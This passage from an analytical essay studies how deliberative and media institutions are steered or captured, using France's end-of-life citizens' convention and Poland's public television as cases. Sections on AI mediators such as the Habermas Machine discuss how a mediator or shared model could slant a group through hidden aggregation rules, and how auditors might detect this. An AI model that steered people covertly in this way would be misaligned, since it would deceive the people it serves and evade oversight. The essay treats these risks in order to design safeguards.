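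The results also depended on which threshold applied. Proposals about palliative care needed 66 per cent, but the report listed proposals on how patients would obtain assisted dying if they received more than 50 per cent. A plan for shared palliative care homes therefore failed with 57 per cent, while a compulsory delay between a patient's first inquiry and formal request was listed with 50.6 per cent. Part of the reason for the lower threshold may be that opponents could tick a box rejecting assisted dying altogether, which lowered the yes vote on every such proposal. Without those opponents, support for the delay rises to 60 per cent, still below the threshold for palliative care. But the lower threshold didn't help only supporters of assisted dying, since a delay restricts it.

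Théophile Pénigaud, who observed both the climate and the end-of-life conventions, points to a more general source of influence. Unlike a parliament, a convention has no parties or rules of procedure to help it reach decisions. Much of the task of bringing people to an agreement therefore falls to the committee and the facilitators, which raises doubts about whose agreement it is. Another observer, Andéol Lê Quan Phong, found that the committee designed the procedure as it went along and wavered between producing collective decisions and mapping the range of informed opinion.

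Ehsassi, a guarantor, and Landemore, a member of the committee, add that the committee's president and CESE staff made several decisions without consulting the rest of the committee. For example, the president's welcome speech presented the CESE's view of the members' role, although other committee members had asked to contribute. Both writers wanted the convention to succeed, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise.

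### Telling steering from ordinary agenda-setting

A convention's organizer has to decide who speaks first and what goes on the ballot. Scheduling a Belgian doctor first because she is free that weekend is setting an agenda, but it is steering if the organizer does it because early speakers tend to win people over. The programme looks the same in both cases, so outsiders need other evidence to tell which happened.

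- **Records of reasons.** Minutes and private messages could show whether anyone chose an option because of its likely effect on the result. The evaluators had access to minutes and video recordings of the committee's meetings, though not necessarily to conversations outside them.

- **The direction of mistakes.** If organizers are merely careless, their mistakes should hurt both sides. If nearly every unclear ballot and late speaker hurts the same side, carelessness becomes a poor explanation.

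- **Parallel groups.** Organizers could divide members at random into several assemblies, vary the order of speakers or the wording of votes, and compare the results. This would measure how much a choice matters, though not why somebody made it. The Finnish researchers assigned people to groups at random in this way, but France ran each convention only once.

- **Results across conventions.** One result that pleases the government proves little. If ten conventions in a row endorse policies that the government had already chosen, including unpopular ones, steering becomes much more likely.

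On the evidence so far, the organizers influenced the result but probably didn't steer it towards assisted dying. When opponents complained, the committee changed the procedure in their favour. The result was also close to public opinion. More than eight in ten people in national surveys support medically assisted suicide for very old people with an incurable illness. The convention was more cautious than the public about access without medical conditions, with 22 per cent in favour compared with 56 per cent in a January 2023 survey. Hoibian and colleagues can't say whether deliberation or recruitment explains this gap, and the questions were worded differently.

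However, this convention was an easy test of the safeguards. A large majority of the public already supported assisted dying, so an organizer who wanted the convention to support it could have expected that result without interfering. A convention on a subject where the government and the public disagreed would be a better test.

### How the safeguards performed

| Safeguard | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
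|---|---|---|
| Live debates and a published list of speakers | Outsiders could check the balance of the programme | The list doesn't show who chose each speaker, or why |
| Guarantors | They attended committee meetings and took up complaints | The president of the CESE appointed them, and they began after recruitment had finished |
| Minority statements | Opponents' arguments appear in the report beside the majority's | The committee created separate opinion groups only at the fifth of nine sessions |
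| Members' control over the agenda | Members chosen by lot joined review meetings and press conferences | Members won these rights one at a time during the convention |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | Members got quick answers to factual questions, and observers recorded the process | Most of the research appeared after the votes |

Members' control had the least promising start. A majority of the committee first voted against letting members attend its review meetings, which the climate convention had allowed, but the committee later admitted four at a time. Only the committee's president spoke for the convention at press conferences until about 40 members signed a statement saying they could represent themselves better. The committee then let volunteers take part, and when others complained that the same people kept appearing, it drew names from the whole membership.

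A complaint also led to the opinion groups, in which people who shared a position worked out their arguments together. Ehsassi and Landemore report that opponents of assisted dying grew more confident in these groups and that the convention did not split into factions. In the evaluators' survey, 57 per cent said the groups encouraged debate, while 27 per cent said they limited the clash of views. On the last weekend, a leading opponent thanked the majority for giving the minority half the speaking time and half the space in the report.

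Quieter members had less success. Only 53 per cent of respondents thought the facilitators had largely put people on an equal footing, and 40 per cent thought they had partly done so. One complained that confident "leaders" drowned out people who were less sure of themselves. Someone with no firm view belongs to no opinion group and may have nobody to complain on their behalf, although their uncertainty might be worth hearing.

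In the guarantors' own assessment, *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens’ Convention*, Reuchamps, Reber and colleagues (2024) argue that organizers should not write ballot questions alone and that members could deliberate about the wording. They also admit that the box for opponents made some results almost impossible to interpret. A person who rejects assisted dying may still have a view on which safeguards it would need, but a vote against the whole idea does not record it.

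The guarantors are less convincing about manipulation. A few members claimed that the organizers were manipulating them, and some took their case to sceptical journalists. The guarantors reply that these members were often the ones trying to manipulate the process. They may be right, but the officials of a captured convention would give the same answer. A body independent of the CESE could have investigated both accusations with more authority.

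### An AI in the facilitator's seat

A national convention is expensive, and a facilitator with 30 people can't give each much time. An AI system could read everything that thousands of people write and look for common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms of it, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

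The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions often moved closer together afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms and didn't simply repeat the majority's view. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

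A 56 per cent preference is a modest advantage, and it measures only what people like. The machine selects statements that it predicts members will endorse, so their endorsement is no more proof of quality than a user's approval of an agreeable chatbot. A group can agree on a statement because it has found a better answer or because the wording avoids their disagreement. A convention on assisted dying could easily agree on "the dignity of patients", a phrase that both sides already use.

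*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), by a researcher now at Meta and the observer of the French conventions, proposes a more limited role for AI. An "AI reflector" would summarize people's considered opinions, including what they agree on, which tensions they can't resolve, and the reasons and emotions behind their positions. People could use the summary to guide their further thinking, but it wouldn't bind anyone. The French members did something similar without AI when they described eight positions on assisted dying in their report, from keeping the present law to allowing access for anyone who asks.

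Revel and Pénigaud argue that no method can discover the will of the people, because it does not exist apart from the procedure used to find it. Polls rest on the assumption that a small sample can stand for everyone. Software such as Pol.is, which lets participants rate one another's comments, rests on the assumption that a comment represents the group if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. Summaries written by a language model also rest on assumptions, but these are harder to see. Revel and Pénigaud fear that officials will treat such a summary as a decision, or use it to justify one they have already made.

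Suppose four members of a group support assisted dying and one opposes it. The AI drafts two statements and predicts how each person would rate them out of 10. The supporters would each give 9 to a statement in favour of a new law, and the opponent would give it 1. The supporters would each give 7 to a statement that puts better palliative care first and allows assisted dying only in rare cases, and the opponent would give it 5. The first statement wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the rule is to pick the highest average, but the second wins if the rule is to protect the least satisfied person. Neither statement misrepresents anyone, but whoever sets this hidden rule decides what the group appears to think.

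### Who would control the mediator?

If the CESE replaced its facilitators with an AI, the developer would train it, the governance committee would probably write its instructions, and the members would see only its summaries. Ehsassi and Landemore describe some of the human facilitators as outstanding and a minority as disengaged. One advantage of this variation is that a biased facilitator affects one table at a time, whereas a biased AI would affect every table in the same direction.

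An AI mediator could also be much easier to inspect. Nobody can repeat a weekend of the convention with a different facilitator, but an auditor could give the AI the same opinions under different instructions and see how the summary changes. The auditor could also read the statements the AI drafted and rejected. This would partly close the gap in Christiano's defence against manipulation, where Alice's AI never sees the drafts Bob's AI discards. These checks would work only if the committee had to publish the instructions and keep complete records.

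Members could choose the rule for combining opinions before they knew which statement it would favour. They could also use two mediators from unrelated developers, compare the two statements, and write their own if they disliked both. The guarantors would need technical staff and the power to stop the system, and someone other than the committee they supervise should appoint them.

Revel and Pénigaud mention a more radical proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies and use their conclusions to align powerful AI. Simulated members would cost little and could meet every day. But in Paris, members' complaints led to the opinion groups, the extra box on the ballot and the changes to press conferences. Simulated members would complain only if their designers had made them able to, and the designers could delete any members who complained.

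### What a sanctuary would lack

The convention lasted 27 days, and its members went home between sessions. They could talk to their families, read any newspaper and visit hospitals that the organizers hadn't chosen. One member set up a WhatsApp group so that members could talk outside the official programme. Anyone could leave, and one of the original 185 left to start a job. In a permanent environment, members would have far more to lose by complaining.

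The convention's small size was also a protection, because it left about 50 million adults in France outside. A sanctuary would have no such outsiders. Hoibian and colleagues could compare the convention's conclusions with the views of people who had not taken part. If an administrator had steered the members, their conclusions might have looked strange to everyone else, and parliament was free to reject them.

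Members who felt manipulated could also take their story to journalists who disliked the convention, and the organizers couldn't stop them. A hostile press was one of the few safeguards that the organizers had not designed or appointed. But the guarantors regretted that members went to these journalists, and called for closer monitoring of such behaviour at future conventions.

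## Capture of Polish public television, with private competitors still on air

The French organizers couldn't stop unhappy members from going to the press. Journalists outside the institution had much more to do in Poland, where the party that won power in 2015 took control of public television and kept it for eight years. Private stations stayed on air throughout, so the case shows how far competitors can protect people when somebody captures one provider. It also tests whether a later government can restore a captured institution without capturing it in turn.

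### How Law and Justice took control

Telewizja Polska (TVP) is Poland's state-owned broadcaster, and the law requires its programmes to be "pluralistic, impartial and well-balanced". According to Notes from Poland's *State TV news seen as least objective by Poles* (2024), whichever parties were in power had long influenced public media, but the bias reached an unprecedented level after 2015.

Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, won the parliamentary election that October. One of its first laws ended the contracts of the people running public television and radio, the International Press Institute reports. PiS also put the broadcasters under the treasury ministry and let officials hire and fire station directors and journalists, according to a 2023 New York Post opinion article. In January 2016 Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, became head of TVP.

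PiS later gave the power of appointment to a new body, the National Media Council. Its five members serve six-year terms. Parliament chooses three, and the president appoints two to represent opposition parties. A party with a parliamentary majority can therefore fill most of the seats, and its appointees can stay after it loses an election. This could keep the same party in control for longer than appointment by a minister would, even though a council sounds more independent.

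ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), analysed TVP's election coverage in *Republic of Poland, Parliamentary Elections, 15 October 2023* (2024). On TVP1's main evening news, the largest opposition group, Civic Coalition, received 43 per cent of the political coverage, compared with 28 per cent for PiS and 9 per cent for the government. About 80 per cent of Civic Coalition's coverage was negative, while almost all coverage of PiS and the government was positive, so counting minutes alone could have wrongly suggested that TVP favoured the opposition. TVP journalists used phrases such as "pure evil" to describe the coalition's leader, Donald Tusk.

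OSCE observers had publicly made similar criticisms in 2019 and 2020, according to Notes from Poland's *Use of state resources by ruling party made elections uneven* (2023). Poland's broadcasting regulator, KRRiT, had a constitutional duty to protect the public interest. During the 2023 campaign the election commission asked it to monitor coverage, but it chose only to answer complaints. Of the 44 it reviewed, 40 concerned the public broadcaster, and ODIHR concluded that KRRiT had failed to curb the bias.

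### What the coverage did to viewers

The best evidence on viewers concerns religious practice, which is closer to moral reflection than voting is. After 2015 TVP promoted the Catholic Church as well as PiS, and it largely ignored scandals about priests who had abused children. TVN, an American-owned private network, reported them. Whether a household could receive TVN with an ordinary aerial depended partly on the hills between it and the nearest transmitter. *Independent Media, Propaganda, and Religiosity* (Grosfeld, Madinier and colleagues, 2023) uses this chance variation in reception to compare churchgoing in 2,478 municipalities from 2009 to 2019.

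Before PiS came to power, attendance at mass fell at a similar rate in places with and without TVN. Afterwards it kept falling at the old rate where people could receive TVN, but fell more slowly where they couldn't. The gap had reached 0.69 percentage points by 2019. The researchers estimate that propaganda slowed the decline in attendance by 28 per cent in places without TVN. In the same places, the share of Catholics taking Communion rose slightly instead of falling.

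The effect is small, but the evidence for it is fairly convincing because the two groups of municipalities diverged only after TVP's coverage changed. The comparison doesn't isolate TVP's influence, since state radio and subsidized newspapers carried a similar message almost everywhere. It also can't separate the effect of TVN from that of Polsat, another private network that uses the same transmitters.

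The result also doesn't show which group of viewers ended up with better-founded views. Grosfeld and colleagues estimate that watching TVN instead of TVP persuaded 11.5 per cent of the churchgoers it reached to stop attending, while state media persuaded only 4.6 per cent of non-attenders to start. A devout viewer might therefore regard TVN as the stronger manipulator. The researchers respond that TVN didn't aim to reduce church attendance and that viewers were responding to facts. They tested this in an online experiment with 9,416 people. Participants who read about the abuse cases, with links to the original reports, trusted the Church less than a control group did, and the effect lasted two to four weeks.

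Access to TVN affected support for PiS less than it affected churchgoing. The effect on support was small and statistically insignificant, although access raised turnout, perhaps by mobilizing both sides. In 2023 PiS lost its majority despite what ODIHR described as a clear advantage from state resources and public media. Notes from Poland's *We made propaganda worse than under communism* (2023) reports that Marcin Wolski, a TVP personality, complained afterwards that propaganda aimed at the party's core voters had been a waste of money because they would have voted for it anyway.

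### What the private stations changed

Some viewers left TVP, the public broadcaster, for TVN, a private competitor. The two channels' main evening news programmes had equal ratings until 2015, but by 2019 TVN's drew 21 per cent of prime-time viewers and TVP's drew 15.7 per cent. Grosfeld and colleagues estimate that 14.5 per cent of the channels' combined audience switched from TVP to TVN. They also cite polls in which the share of Poles who trusted TVP's news fell from 89 per cent in 2012 to 51 per cent in 2021.

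The viewers who stayed with TVP were mostly people who liked what they heard. In a 2023 survey, 70 per cent of voters for PiS and its allies relied mainly on TVP for news, and 69 per cent of Civic Coalition voters relied on TVN. *Így einstandolta Donald Tusk a lengyel közmédiát* (2026), an article in the conservative Hungarian magazine Mandiner, reports these figures. It also presents a defence of TVP by Ordo Iuris, a conservative Polish legal institute, which argues that private stations leaned left, so a right-wing public broadcaster made the market as a whole more diverse.

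ODIHR's monitoring partly supports this, since TVN's coverage of PiS was mostly negative and most of the private media ODIHR monitored were critical of the party. But taxpayers of every party paid for TVP, which had a legal duty to be impartial. Two stations slanted in opposite directions also don't give balanced coverage to someone who watches only one of them.

PiS also tried to weaken the competition. TVN's share of state-controlled companies' spending on television advertising fell from 22.3 per cent in 2015 to 1.6 per cent in 2017, although its audience had grown relative to TVP's. Polsat's share rose from 15.8 to 33.9 per cent over the same period, and observers noticed that its news had become milder towards the government. In 2021 the state-controlled oil company Orlen bought a publisher with 20 of the country's 24 regional dailies, and many senior editors soon lost their jobs.

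In the summer of 2021 the lower house of parliament passed a PiS bill to limit foreign ownership of media, which critics saw as an attempt to force TVN's American owner to sell. The network's news channel, TVN24, was also waiting for a new licence, which it received two days before the old one expired. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, vetoed the bill that December. Grosfeld and colleagues attribute TVN's independence partly to open support from the US State Department. Polsat, which had a Polish owner and no such support, had given in much earlier.

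Switching from TVP to a private competitor became harder in 2022, when Poland changed its standard for terrestrial television. Households with old receivers lost TVN and Polsat, but the authorities, citing national security, let TVP keep using the old format. Notes from Poland's *1.5 million Polish homes to only have access to state TV* (2022) gave an early estimate of the number affected. ODIHR later put the number at 900,000 households, which had direct television access only to the public broadcaster until the end of 2023.

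### The takeover of December 2023

In *Restoring Poland's Media Freedom*, published a few days after PiS lost the election, Wójcik (2023) set out a legal way to reverse the capture. Parliament could make KRRiT independent again and abolish the National Media Council, but this would require new laws, which Duda was likely to veto.

Tusk's new government took office in December and quickly used the state's rights as TVP's owner to dismiss the board. Some channels went off the air. The National Media Council, which PiS appointees still dominated, responded by naming its own chief executive, according to the Reuters Institute. TVP now had two rival managements. The government then put the public broadcasters into liquidation, a procedure for winding up companies, which let it install a liquidator to run TVP while the station kept broadcasting.

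There is a reasonable case for acting this way. The council's six-year terms would have protected PiS's managers until well after voters rejected the party, and TVP could have campaigned for it in the local, European and presidential elections of the next 18 months. Reformers who follow every rule written by the party that captured an institution may never get it back. But the next government can use the same argument. If PiS returns to power, it can say that Tusk captured TVP and cite his example to justify dismissing the board on its first day.

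Whether the takeover became a second capture depends partly on what TVP broadcast afterwards. In a poll that Notes from Poland reported in June 2024, Poles still rated TVP's news channel the least objective. Reputations recover slowly, so the poll is weak evidence about the new coverage. A better test would be to measure each party's airtime and the tone of its coverage, as ODIHR did in 2023.

### Giving up the controls

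A second test is whether the new government gave up the powers it had inherited, and by late 2026 it had not. Public media were still in liquidation in mid-2026, according to Press' *Nowa ustawa medialna pod koniec lipca na biurku prezydenta Karola Nawrockiego*. The culture ministry had drafted a reform, but Tusk halted it in July. RMF24's *Ustawa medialna podzielona. Cienkowska ma gotowe przepisy, czeka na zielone światło Tuska* cites a report that he feared losing control of public media's message. People around him said the reason was that President Karol Nawrocki, Duda's conservative successor, would veto any improvement.

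The culture minister, Marta Cienkowska, has since split the reform into three smaller bills. They would abolish the National Media Council, reform KRRiT and fill management posts by open competition. They would exclude candidates who had belonged to a party in the previous five years or been politically active in the previous ten.

Funding also gives the government a means of control over TVP. In 2026 TVP received nearly 2 billion zloty from the state's budget reserve in five instalments, and the finance minister decided on each one. A station that needs the minister's approval every few months has a strong reason not to annoy him, even if he never contacts the newsroom. Under the reform, the state would pay public media at least 2.5 billion zloty a year, and KRRiT would divide it among the broadcasters, according to Lupa.cz's *Známe detaily rušení televizních poplatků v Polsku. Ministerstvo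 financí je ostře proti*. The finance ministry says the country can't afford this. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, objects that a sum frozen for ten years would lose value to inflation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU urges safeguards for public service media in Poland* (2026).

Poland also has obligations under Article 5 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), which has applied since August 2025. The article requires member states to do four things:

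- ensure that public broadcasters are editorially independent and offer a plurality of information and opinions impartially;
- appoint their managers through open procedures, for terms long enough to make them independent, and dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, with reasons and a right to go to court;
- give them adequate, sustainable and predictable funding under criteria fixed in advance;
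- have an independent body, or a mechanism free from government influence, monitor all this and publish the results.

Both Polish takeovers would have been hard to defend under the rule on dismissals. PiS ended managers' contracts by law, and Tusk's government removed its opponents' managers without first passing a law. Funding by instalment is hardly predictable, yet it continued a year after the rules took effect. Enders Analysis' *EU Media Freedom Act* (2025) calls the law "toothless". A December 2025 monitoring report on Poland found little or no improvement in political capture, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Media a bezpieczeństwo. Czy EMFA pomoże zbudować w Polsce niezależne media publiczne?*.

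Article 5 protects good managers from a bad government by making managers hard to dismiss. Even with better enforcement, it would also make it harder for a reforming government to remove managers installed by the government that captured the broadcaster. If it had applied in 2023, PiS's appointees could have used it to stay. The rule works best when both sides already trust the managers in place.

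Poland has so far removed the people who captured TVP but kept most of the tools they used. Restoration without a second capture may still be possible, since nobody has yet tried the full reform, but Poland's case shows why that reform is hard to pass. The government would have to give up a station it controls, and a president from the other side can block the law in the hope of controlling the station later. One way out would be to pass the new rules now and have them take effect after the next election, because neither side can yet be sure which of them the rules would hurt. Christiano's Alice and Bob had the same reason to promise each other fair treatment before they knew whose AI would win.

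### An illustration: one sanctuary or five providers

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every administrator has a 10 per cent chance of capture, whether it runs a sanctuary for everyone or one of five competing environments. The table compares the sanctuary with three versions of the market. In one, a single provider serves 83 per cent of people, the share the flattering adviser won in the earlier model of the chatbot market. In another, all five providers use the same AI model, which has its own 5 per cent chance of capture.

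| Arrangement | Expected share of people under a captured administrator | At least one captured | Most people under capture | Everyone under capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sanctuary | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent providers of equal size | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five independent providers, one with 83% of people | 10% | 41% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Five equal providers on one AI model | 14.5% | 44% | 5.8% | 5% |

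If five independent providers each have a 10 per cent chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five are captured is 0.001 per cent (0.1⁵). Competition therefore makes some capture about four times as likely as in the sanctuary and total capture 10,000 times less likely. The average person is no safer, since the expected share of people under a captured provider is 10 per cent either way.

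If one provider dominates, the chance that most people live under a captured administrator returns to 10 per cent. The four small providers still offer refuge and criticism, but anyone who wants to steer the population needs to capture only one company.

A shared AI model does more damage, because the probability that every provider is captured is then at least 5 per cent, however many providers there are. People might not notice, either, because someone who suspected her provider could consult the other four, hear the same slanted answer from each and feel reassured. Polish viewers faced a milder version of this problem. TVN and Polsat were rivals with different owners, but they shared transmitters, so a village behind a hill received neither. A regulator that licensed reflection environments could require them to disclose which model they use, and could refuse to let one developer supply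 them all.

Plurality thus lowers the risk of total capture only if the providers are truly independent, and it protects most people only if no provider dominates. Any further benefit depends on people outside the captured environment. Suppose that, whenever at least one of five independent providers remains free, outsiders notice the capture and help half the captured members leave. The expected share of people under capture then falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. In a sanctuary it stays at 10 per cent, because nobody is outside to help. The five providers lose this advantage if outsiders don't notice the capture, or if the members have learned to distrust outsiders.

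Outsiders noticed the capture of Polish public television early, but their help took effect slowly. TVN broadcast what TVP left out, the OSCE published its criticisms, and the US government defended TVN's owner, but TVP remained under PiS's control until the party lost an election. Outsiders can also lose their own independence. TVN faced another change of owner in 2026, and Reporters Without Borders warned that no binding mechanism guaranteed TVN24's editorial independence, as Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Są obawy o zmiany w zespole TVN24* (2026) reports.

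### How television differs from a sealed environment

Monitors could document TVP's bias because it broadcast the same programme to everyone. ODIHR's staff recorded the evening news and tallied its coverage. An AI adviser that held a separate conversation with each person could slant only some of those conversations, and observers who tested it with their own questions might see nothing wrong. They would need a sample of real conversations, which raises a privacy problem that monitoring broadcasts does not.

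The average Pole watched television for more than four and a half hours a day, but also spent time with relatives, colleagues and priests who might disagree with TVP. Most viewers could change channel in a second without losing anything, whereas a member of a reflection environment who switched providers might have to give up years of records and an adviser who knew her well.

PiS controlled what TVP broadcast, but people who had never trusted TVP could vote the party out, and they did. This is the biggest difference from a sealed sanctuary, where every voter who might remove the administrator would have formed their opinion of it inside, with help from advisers the administrator had chosen.
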